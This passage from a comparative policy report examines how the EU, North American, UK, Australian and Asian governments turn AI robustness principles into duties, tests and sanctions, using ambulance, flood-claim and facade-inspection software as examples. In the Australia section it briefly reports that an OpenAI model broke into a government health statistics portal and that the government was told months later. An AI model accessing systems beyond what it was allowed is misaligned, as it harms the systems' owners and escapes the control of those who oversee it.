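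The Omnibus kept the text of Articles 9, 14 and 15 but changed which products they cover. AI that only provides convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent rules under the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit specific duties where existing safety law protects people at least as well. The Omnibus restates an earlier rule that systems meeting the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. These systems must still meet the parts on accuracy and robustness.

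*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only gained time. That is largely right for the robustness duties, since a supplier in 2027 will face the same undefined "appropriate level" as it would have in 2026. The delay could still help if the standards bodies use it to work out what that level means in practice. Meanwhile, people who call an ambulance go without the protection of these duties for another sixteen months.

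### Who decides what is robust enough

Someone has to decide how many heart attacks the ambulance software may miss. If it treats every doubtful call as urgent, it will miss fewer, but it will also send ambulances to people who don't need them, leaving fewer for others. Someone also has to decide whether the software may be less accurate for callers with a foreign accent. Critics of the EU's approach object that these decisions are value judgements, and that legislators have handed them to unelected private bodies by writing "appropriate" into the law and leaving the rest to standards.

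In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. Because the EU's top court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, the group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests. Who writes the standards, and how openly, matters more if the standards contain value judgements than if they settle only technical details.

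In its reply, the European Commission described several safeguards. It decides which standards to request, and it can refuse to cite one that doesn't meet the Act's requirements. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve smaller companies and civil society. After publication, the European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

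These safeguards give public institutions a veto over standards, but little influence over the numerical thresholds in them. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal objectives. When the objective is an "appropriate level" of accuracy, a draft that tolerates one misplaced heart attack in 100 and a draft that tolerates one in 1,000 might both meet it. The Commission had also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which made it hard to refute the claim about large companies.

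The better defence of the system is that legislators could not set an error rate for every kind of high-risk AI, and would struggle to update hundreds of figures as the technology changed. Experts who build and test these systems at least know which targets are achievable. That is a good reason to involve them, but it doesn't show that they should also decide which errors the public has to accept.

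In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November, having found no maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Published minutes would let outsiders see who had argued for which error rate, and why.

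JTC 21 could also standardise how suppliers measure errors and let them decide what error rate is acceptable, as Article 9 already does. The ambulance company would then make the value judgement, and the people who depend on its software would have even less say than they have in a standards committee.

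## How the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia put their principles into practice

The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have no general AI law like the EU's. Their robustness requirements depend mostly on the type of organisation, so a government department may have detailed duties while a private company using the same software has none.

Suppose a company sells software that estimates damage from photographs of a flooded house and recommends a payout. The developers trained it mostly on brick houses in daylight, so it may underestimate the damage to a mobile home photographed by torchlight. It may also accept a photograph of a neighbour's damaged kitchen that a claimant submits as their own. Insurers could use it to settle claims, and a government department could use it to distribute disaster relief.

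### United States: the NIST playbook

NIST's companion playbook, first published in full in March 2023, suggests actions for each subcategory of the framework. Under Measure 2.6, the subcategory on safety, an organisation regularly evaluates its system, shows that the remaining risk is within the limit it has set, and makes sure the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its knowledge limits.

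An American insurer that took this item seriously would need all four of the framework's functions. Under "govern", it would make someone responsible for the claims software. Under "map", it would write down its risk tolerance, for example that no more than one payout in fifty may be more than 20% too low. Under "measure", the playbook suggests stress-testing the system in likely conditions and beyond its known limits, recreating past incidents and near misses, and recording the conditions in which it has failed safely. The insurer could test the software on photographs taken by torchlight, resubmit photographs that it misjudged last year, and submit a month's claims in one night, as might happen after a hurricane. Under "manage", it would give someone the authority and means to switch the software off and pass the claims to human assessors.

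The playbook is more practical than ALTAI, which has a question about tested fallback plans but doesn't describe a test. But the insurer chooses the one-in-fifty limit and can skip Measure 2.6. NIST doesn't check anyone's work and can't penalise anyone. An underpaid customer would have to rely on the insurance contract and state law, which apply whether or not the insurer has used the playbook.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with further actions for 12 risks. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists them. Four concern what a model produces: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confident falsehoods, which NIST calls "confabulation"; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene or degrading content. Another four are data privacy, information security, intellectual property,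 and components from other suppliers. The last four are harmful bias, poor interaction between people and AI (such as relying on it too much), damage to the integrity of public information, and environmental impacts. Robustness is not a separate risk. If the flood software also wrote letters to customers and invented a policy exclusion to justify a low payout, the insurer would find the relevant advice under confabulation.

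NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) partly because the White House's AI Action Plan instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on the framework's web version. Those topics overlap with three of the profile's 12 risks, but not with the advice on stress tests and safe failure.

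Federal agencies have less choice than companies. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced a Biden-era memo on agencies' use of AI but kept many of its safeguards for "high-impact" systems. An agency that relied on the flood software to decide who gets relief would have to test it before using it and monitor it afterwards. If the software couldn't meet the requirements, the agency would have to stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

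Some state law also gives NIST's work limited legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company accused of a violation has a defence if it found the problem through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. But the law targets abuses such as intentional discrimination, so it would not punish an insurer just because its software valued mobile homes inaccurately.

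### Canada: four levels of duties for federal departments

Canada has had a directive for its own departments since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It doesn't apply to systems still in a test environment, to certain independent offices such as the Auditor General's, or to private companies. It would cover a federal department's use of the flood software for disaster relief, but not an insurer's use of it.

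Before launch, the department has to complete and publish a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the project is assigned. The table shows the main differences between the levels, based on the directive's 2023 text and a 2025 Government of Canada guide to peer review.

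| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
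| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

If the flood software scores 90 points, or 53%, it is at Level III, and a person must make the final decision on each payment. The department can deduct 15% from that score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The score then falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, and the software may decide alone. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. None of these categories is about how the system performs in unusual conditions, so the department could remove the human check without ever testing the software on a photograph taken by torchlight.

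The directive describes its levels by how lasting and reversible the effects are, but the questionnaire gives those effects limited weight. The 20 questions about impact are worth 52 points in total, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A project with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31%, which is only Level II. No real project would score quite this way, but the example shows that even a project with a grave and permanent effect needs other kinds of risk to reach a high level.

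The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it can lower the impact level. The department should complete the questionnaire again just before launch, when it ought to know more.

The 2023 text was weaker on robustness than its elaborate structure suggests. Departments had to test for unintended bias and other unfair influences, check that their data were accurate and up to date, and monitor outcomes. At the higher levels, they also needed recovery and continuity plans in case the system became unavailable. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the next revision, added accuracy to the required tests and required departments to record complaints, unexpected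 effects and every time staff overrode the system. If staff overruled the flood software on a third of mobile homes, that record would reveal the problem even if nobody had tested for it. However, the draft dropped the requirement for continuity plans. The government adopted amendments in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring and stronger accountability for senior officials among the improvements.

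In each department, a named senior official is responsible for compliance, and the chief information officer's staff at the Treasury Board Secretariat oversee it across the government. Journalists and applicants can also check the answers because they are published. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. The department must also give applicants any available means of challenging a decision, which would probably matter more to a family with a flooded home than a sanction against the department.

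### United Kingdom: five principles for existing regulators

In February 2024 the British government asked the main regulators to explain by the end of April how they would apply the five principles. Each regulator had to connect the principles to rules it could already enforce.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the main conduct regulator for British insurers. Its April 2024 reply matched "safety, security and robustness" to existing duties, including those on skill and care, risk controls and operational resilience. The resilience rules require an insurer to identify its important services, set a limit on disruption to each, and test whether it can stay within those limits. If paying claims is one of those services, the insurer needs a plan for when the flood software crashes. Another rule requires it to handle claims promptly and fairly, which would help the owner of the undervalued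 mobile home. The FCA can fine an insurer that breaks these rules and make it compensate customers. But the rules don't set an error rate for AI or require tests on badly lit photographs.

Other regulators have set more specific expectations. Since May 2024 the Bank of England has expected large banks to have independent staff validate their models, including AI models. That policy doesn't cover insurers, so an insurer's model for valuing a flooded house may not get the check that a bank's mortgage model gets. In 2024 the medical devices regulator opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on a few products to learn what safety evidence it should demand. Stricter rules on monitoring medical devices already in use took effect in June 2025.

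The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decided against rules specific to AI and began helping selected firms test their systems in live use. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see what would happen, and recommended stress tests based on AI failures. Such a test could show what would happen if ten insurers relied on the same flood software and it failed after a storm, which no insurer could learn from its own tests alone.

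Britain's approach works best where a regulator already has strong powers and technical staff. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must obey data protection and equality law, but no regulator licenses such products or routinely checks their accuracy.

### Australia: from eight principles to six practices

Australia has no equivalent of Canada's impact levels for companies, but its voluntary advice has become much more detailed. In September 2024 it published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, whose ten guardrails were mainly for organisations that use AI. The October 2025 guidance that replaced it also covers developers.

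The fifth of its six practices, "Test and monitor", would give the insurer far more to do than the one-sentence aim of 2019. According to the Australian Government, an organisation should set clear acceptance criteria and choose tests that reflect the system's intended use, context and risks. If the supplier has already tested the flood software, the insurer should ask for the methods and results and compare them with its own criteria. The person accountable for the system then authorises its use in writing, giving reasons based on the results. After launch, the insurer should track performance, review it regularly with experts and other interested people, and have a response ready for every foreseeable problem.

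General-purpose systems and riskier uses also need an independent review of the tests, but the reviewer can be from inside the organisation. Under the sixth practice, on human control, the insurer should decide in advance what would make it retire the software, and should keep another way of doing critical work.

The written authorisation may be the most useful of these steps, because someone must put their name to a decision that might otherwise happen by default. The insurer still chooses its own acceptance criteria. Ignoring the guidance carries no penalty, but the insurer could face consequences under general law. According to the guidance, inaccurate output may breach consumer guarantees, such as the guarantee that services come with due care and skill, and a careless organisation may be liable for negligence. A thorough test report could help the insurer show that it took care, but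 it could also show that the insurer knew about the torchlight problem and launched the software anyway.

### What happened to Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the government also proposed to make a similar list of guardrails compulsory for AI in high-risk settings. It abandoned that plan in the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. According to the law firm MinterEllison's summary, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, there would be no standalone AI Act either, and Australia would continue to rely on existing laws. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal". A new A$30 million AI Safety Institute would help the government deal with particular harms.

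The Australian government changed direction again in 2026. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). It then emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

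On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) adds that companies that break the rules could face heavy penalties from a new regulator. It is not yet clear when the bill will reach parliament, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

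These duties would not replace the abandoned guardrails, which would have applied to risky uses of AI however modest the model. The new duties depend on how advanced the developer's models are, so the new regulator would probably have no authority over the maker of the flood software or the insurer that uses it.

One smaller duty does affect ordinary companies. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) points out that this duty applies even if a person reviews the output. The insurer would have to disclose that it uses such software, but not how often the software is wrong.

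### Dividing a principle among executives, managers and engineers

Even the detailed guidance leaves organisations to work out who should check what. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, addresses this with questions for different roles. The researchers extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including ALTAI, the NIST framework and Canada's impact assessment. They merged overlapping questions and added some based on the EU's AI Act and an international standard for AI management. The final version has 245 questions under Australia's eight principles. Of these, 42 cover reliability and safety, divided into system performance, testing, reliability, resilience and adverse impact.

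The questions have three levels of detail. Lee and colleagues illustrate them with transparency. An executive considers whether all users can understand the system's output, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a practitioner whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model. For the robustness of the flood software, a similar set might be:

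- **Executive:** Does the software value homes fairly after a major flood?
- **Manager:** Did the team plan tests for poor photographs and unusual homes?
- **Engineer:** Have you measured the error separately for dark photographs and for mobile homes?

The detailed answers are meant to support the general ones, so an executive who answers yes should be able to point to the engineer's measurements. This is an advantage over a single questionnaire, in which a manager might answer for everyone. But most of the questions are yes-or-no, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge could encourage box-ticking. In a later version for investors, they added measures such as the number of incidents a company has reported to outsiders.

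CSIRO's researchers tried an early version on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation in 2023. They interviewed each team for 90 minutes, using three to five questions per principle, and returned a few months later with more detailed ones. The questions uncovered new risks. The leader of a drug-discovery project, for example, had not considered who owned the chemical formulas stored at partner universities. But participants found the full list excessive for some systems, and several questions came too early. Reliability and safety were hard to assess because teams that had barely started couldn't say much about their models' accuracy. In response, the researchers linked each question to a stage of development.

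The trial couldn't show whether dividing the questions by role works, because the teams had little hierarchy and their leaders knew enough to answer at all three levels. In a large insurance company, by contrast, the executive who vouches for the flood software may never have met the engineer who tested it. The trial also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the questions made any system safer.

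### Duties, evidence and sanctions

The table compares the main instrument in each country. It leaves out the US memo for federal agencies and Australia's planned duties for the most advanced developers.

| Country | Duty-holder | Trigger | Required action | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | The organisation's own choice | None required; advice to set a risk tolerance, test, monitor and prepare for shutdown | The organisation's own records | None |
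| Canada: directive | Federal departments | A system that makes or supports a decision about a person's rights or interests | Assess impact, test and monitor; more duties at higher levels | Published assessment; published expert review from Level II | Measures under the Financial Administration Act |
| United Kingdom: five principles | Regulators apply them; companies follow sector rules | An activity that a regulator already supervises | Depends on the sector, such as resilience tests for insurers | Whatever the sector's rules require | The regulator's existing powers, such as fines |
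| Australia: October 2025 guidance | Any organisation that develops or uses AI and adopts it | The organisation's own choice | None required; advice to set acceptance criteria, test, monitor and keep an alternative | Test records and written authorisation | None under the guidance; general law may apply |

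## How Singapore, Japan, South Korea, China and India put their principles into practice

Singapore, Japan and India rely mainly on voluntary guidance, as the United States and Australia do. South Korea and China have binding AI rules, but few of them concern whether an ordinary product keeps working when conditions change.

Suppose a company sells software that searches drone photographs of tower blocks for cracks and loose tiles. It may miss a loose tile because rain darkened the wall or wind shook the drone, and the tile may later fall on a pedestrian. A newer version includes an AI agent that writes a report for the building's owner and books the repairs.

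### Singapore: a checklist and a test kit

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is mostly practical advice, including on how closely people should supervise a system. Under the 2020 edition, an organisation decides this by estimating how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. For example, if a system checks photographs of a building for loose tiles, a missed tile can kill someone, so an engineer should probably look at the photographs too. The framework also recommends several technical measures, including robustness, for the functions that affect people most. No authority checks whether companies follow this advice.

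AI Verify is more specific. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched this free set of checks and software tests in 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify testing framework* has 11 principles, with separate entries for safety, security and robustness. Each checklist item gives an outcome, the steps that lead to it, and the evidence that a company has taken them. The *Complete Process Checklist* in the software contains 85 checks, including nine for safety, 14 for security and seven for robustness. A company may answer yes to a check only if it has documents to support the answer.

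The checklist is stricter than the EU's ALTAI questionnaire because it requires documents. But a document can show that a company took a step without showing that the step worked. For example, one robustness check, listed in a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a data policy think tank, calls for measures to ensure the quality of development data. The facade company could meet it by deleting every blurred photograph from its training data, but this might make the software perform worse on windy days, when more photographs are blurred.

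The software also runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, but not for safety or security. The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes the robustness test, which would work like this on the facade software:

1. The company supplies its model and a set of photographs, each labelled with the correct answer, such as "loose tile" or "sound".
2. The tool measures how often the model is right about the original photographs.
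3. It scatters black and white dots over a photograph until the model gives a wrong answer.
4. It removes the dots little by little, as long as the answer stays wrong. The final photograph may look almost like the original but still fools the model.
5. It measures how often the model is right about the altered photographs, and counts the photographs it failed to alter successfully.
6. The company puts the two scores into a report, as a bar chart with a standard explanation.

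This method, called a boundary attack, needs only the model's answers, so a tester can use it without knowing how the model works. The scores are hard to interpret because the attack keeps only alterations that fool the model, so almost any model should get a poor second score. The amount of noise the attack needed would be more informative, but the foundation doesn't list it as an output. The foundation also warns that the test has not been tried much on tabular data, but the sample command in its guide to *Robustness Tests* runs it on credit data.

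The foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* would be more useful to the facade company. It alters photographs in 19 ways, including rain, fog, motion blur and low brightness, and measures the model's accuracy at five levels of severity for each. The company might learn that its software judges 90% of photographs correctly with simulated light rain but only 60% with heavy rain.

Neither tool has a pass mark. According to the *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the software "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". A building owner could use the results to compare two suppliers, but only if both had tested their models on the same photographs.

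### Singapore's advice on agents and its rules for banks

AI Verify's robustness tests are for models that classify or predict, so they don't cover the agent that books repairs. The foundation extended its checklist to generative AI in May 2025. Singapore also has a 2024 governance framework for generative AI, which gives advice in nine areas, such as testing, security and incident reporting. IMDA published the first version of a separate framework for agents, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in January and has since replaced it with version 1.5.

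Under the January text, the company should give its agent only the tools and data it needs. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, and anything unusual, such as a repair quote far above the normal price. Before launch, the company should test whether the agent completes its task, follows procedures, uses the right tools and handles errors and rare cases. It should test each step as well as the final report, and repeat the tests because an agent may act differently on the same input. After launch, it should introduce the agent gradually, monitor it, and have a fallback ready for a serious malfunction.

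IMDA's advice on human approval is more demanding than the EU AI Act's rule that overseers should remain aware of the risk of over-reliance. IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. For example, an auditor could put a report with a known error into an engineer's queue and check whether the engineer approves it.

The framework also covers multi-agent risks, which most of the documents in the MIT project leave out. It recommends testing agents together, because one agent's mistake can spread to others. Its examples involve agents in the same business or supply chain. The facade company can test its own agents together, but it can't easily test what happens after a typhoon, when a hundred building owners' agents all try to book the same repair crews.

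Singapore's agentic AI framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If a company's agent cancels an urgent repair, the company can't avoid liability by blaming the agent.

On 7 October 2026 the central bank issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), institutions should make clear who is accountable and manage risks throughout a system's life, including for AI bought from other companies. An insurer that used the facade software to set premiums would therefore have to examine its supplier's product. The expectations on oversight start in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy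 Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines have no fines of their own, but the central bank can consider poor compliance when it supervises an institution.

### Japan: guidance for each role

Japan's 2019 Social Principles were too general for a company to carry out. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, are more practical. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) dates the current version, 1.2, to 31 March 2026. The main text sets out values and principles. Nine appendices explain, with examples, how to apply them (Minoda, *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business*, 2026).

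The guidelines distinguish AI developers, AI providers and business users, according to an outline by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. For the facade software, the developer should consider how the model performs in unexpected conditions and how to limit the harm if it fails. The provider, which turns the model into an inspection service, should explain the conditions in which the service works. The building owner should stay within those conditions, for example by not flying the drone in a storm.

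This division of roles fills a gap in the OECD's robustness clause, which doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. Written roles also make it harder for a developer and a building owner to blame each other. But the guidelines don't set an accuracy level for any of the three, and nobody has to report whether they followed the guidelines.

The AI promotion law of May 2025 doesn't change this much. Under the law, the government draws up a national AI plan, and businesses are supposed to cooperate with its policies. Officials can study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and give the businesses involved guidance and advice. The law has no fines so far, though the proposed amendments would add penalties. TCL Portal's *Japan's AI Governance* (2026) calls it "a direction-setter and an enabler, not a rulebook" and considers damage to a company's reputation the main sanction.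 If a tile fell on someone, officials could ask why the software had missed it, but the victim would have to seek compensation under ordinary liability law.

The Japanese government has more influence as a customer. In June 2026 it approved new guidelines on how its departments buy and use generative AI. They cover high-risk uses and the role of each department's chief AI officer, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. A department that wanted the report-writing agent could refuse to buy it without test results. Losing that contract might matter more to a small supplier than a letter of advice.

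### South Korea: duties based on computing power and use

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists its three sets of duties, which concern the safety of "high-performance" AI, the use of "high-impact" AI, and transparency about generative AI.

The duties for high-performance AI depend on how much computation was used to train the system. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), drawing on a ministry notice about the Act's implementing decree, gives the threshold as a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the threshold as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed instead. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about three years to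 reach the total.

The operator of a system above the threshold may have to manage its risks throughout its life, take measures to protect users, and report the results to the science ministry. Only the largest AI developers train models on this scale. The facade software would be far below the threshold even if it missed many tiles. Officials called these duties a world first, although the EU had applied safety duties to the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, at a threshold one-tenth as high.

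The duties for high-impact AI depend on what a system does. The Act lists areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and lending. Tower blocks aren't on the list, but the same software might count as high-impact if a railway operator used it on bridges. The operator would then need a risk management plan, human oversight, measures to protect users, and documents showing what it had done. It would also have to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. These duties resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but they include no direct equivalent of Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness.

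The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys such an order. Fines are also on hold, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year in a notice on the draft decree. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves.

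Accounts differ on what the final decree contains. Yoo reported that the ministry would finalise it largely as drafted, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the signed text left out the draft provisions on safety, transparency and enforcement. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, treats the duties as in force and advises companies to check their compliance before they launch a product. The Act leaves the computing threshold to the decree, so if the decree sets no figure, the duties for high-performance AI would not apply to any system.

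### China: a voluntary framework and binding content rules

China's most detailed list of AI risks comes from Technical Committee 260, a national body that writes cybersecurity standards. It released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a "toolbox" rather than a new law.

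Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. Poor robustness is in the first group, which would include the facade company's problem with dark or blurred photographs. The framework matches the risks with technical and organisational measures. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework also makes specific recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

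According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the new version also covers effects on the labour market and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It introduces a method for grading risks by where a system operates, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. A facade-inspection system used by one landlord would therefore rank lower than the same system used in every large city. China's voluntary framework covers more of the MIT risk categories than Australia's eight principles do, including dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

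China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must take steps to make the output more accurate and reliable, but the Measures don't specify how accurate it must be. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service. A facade company's agent would probably be exempt if only building owners used it, but a public chatbot that let residents report cracks would be covered.

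CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is an English translation of a more detailed national standard. According to CSET, the standard is based on a technical document from February 2024. Unlike AI Verify, the 2024 document has pass marks. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

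These figures are more exact than anything in the EU guidelines, the OECD principles or the NIST framework, but they mainly apply to content. The document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A true statement can fail the test because it is politically unacceptable. The document also covers accuracy, reliability and backups, but sets no comparable pass marks for them. A chatbot could therefore meet the content threshold and still give residents bad advice about a crack in their wall.

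### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English titles of the same Chinese document can differ. The official English version of the 2025 framework uses "Safety", as does SESEC, while CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "Security". In the title of the standard that CSET translated, *wangluo anquan* ("network *anquan*") becomes "Cybersecurity" and *anquan* on its own becomes "Safety".

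Differences in translation make keyword counts unreliable. The pattern that Tidjon and Khomh used to find safety in AI documents would match SESEC's title but not CADE's, though both refer to the same text. A researcher could mistake a change of translator for growing Chinese interest in safety.

The English terms "AI safety" and "AI security" can also mislead readers about a document's scope. The Chinese framework covers accidents and systems that escape human control, as readers might expect from "AI safety", but it also covers what the Carnegie Endowment calls "information content risks", a long-standing priority of the Communist Party. Readers who see "AI security" might expect a text about hackers and miss the parts about accidents.

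Chinese drafters can distinguish safety from security. Engineers can write *gongneng anquan*, "functional safety", when they mean protection against equipment failure. Japan writes "safety" with the same two characters as *anquan*, but the separate security heading in its business guidelines uses a borrowed English word, *sekyuriti*. When comparing a Chinese text with an English one, it is more reliable to look for particular failures than to compare their terms. For the facade software, a reader could check whether the text covers a photograph blurred by the wind and whether it covers a hacked drone.

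### India: seven principles and existing law

In November 2025, India's IT ministry released guidelines with seven new principles, called "sutras", rather than reusing those from 2021. JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) traces the sutras to a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors* lists all seven, which include "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability" and "Innovation over Restraint".

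The safety sutra calls for robust systems that can detect anomalies and give early warnings. The facade software could follow it by marking photographs that are too dark to judge, so that an engineer knows to fly the drone again. The sutra doesn't specify how many dark photographs the software should catch. Because the sutra also covers sustainability, a company can claim progress on it by moving to more efficient servers.

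The guidelines contain the sutras, recommendations and an action plan, according to a document from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The drafting committee had instructions to draw on existing laws, and it did not recommend a separate AI law for now. The facade company would therefore have to worry more about consumer protection and negligence law than about the guidelines, which are voluntary.

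The ministry plans a governance group, a committee of experts and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute, according to BestMediaInfo's *MeitY's new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework*. It also wants a system for reporting incidents. If building owners in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata all reported tiles that the software had missed during the monsoon, officials could spot a shared fault that no single owner would have noticed. The system depends on companies being willing to report their own failures.

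### Values and enforcement compared with the West

On robustness and safety, these countries differ from Western ones more in enforcement than in values. The AI Verify Foundation describes its testing framework as consistent with those of the EU, the OECD and the United States. Japan's ministry intended its business guidelines to stay aligned with foreign principles. An expert in China Daily called Framework 2.0 a response to shared ideas such as trustworthy AI. Issuers and state media have reasons to stress agreement, but the texts mostly support their claims. Most of the technical concerns in all five countries' documents resemble those in the OECD's robustness clause.

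The clearest difference in values is that China treats politically unacceptable content as a safety problem. India's preference for innovation over restraint also differs from the EU group's view that its requirements are equally important, though the UK and US governments would not find it strange.

Enforcement doesn't divide neatly between Asia and the West. Singapore's test kit lets the user decide what error rate is acceptable, as NIST does. South Korea's law resembles the EU's, but the EU's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is several hundred times larger. China sets pass marks and can suspend a service, but the pass marks apply to chatbot answers. None of the five countries' AI instruments specifies how many loose tiles the facade software may miss.

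| Country and instrument | Duty-holder | Trigger | Required action | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: model frameworks and AI Verify | Organisations that adopt them | The organisation's own choice | None required; advice to assess risk, test, monitor and involve people | Completed checks with documents; test report | None; general law may apply |
| Singapore: central bank's AI guidelines | Financial institutions | Use of AI, from October 2027 | Assign accountability and manage risks, including suppliers' | Records for the supervisor | No fine of their own; closer supervision possible |
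| Japan: business guidelines and 2025 law | Developers, providers and business users | Development, supply or use of AI in business | Voluntary measures for each role; cooperation with government policy | The company's own records | Guidance and advice; penalties proposed |
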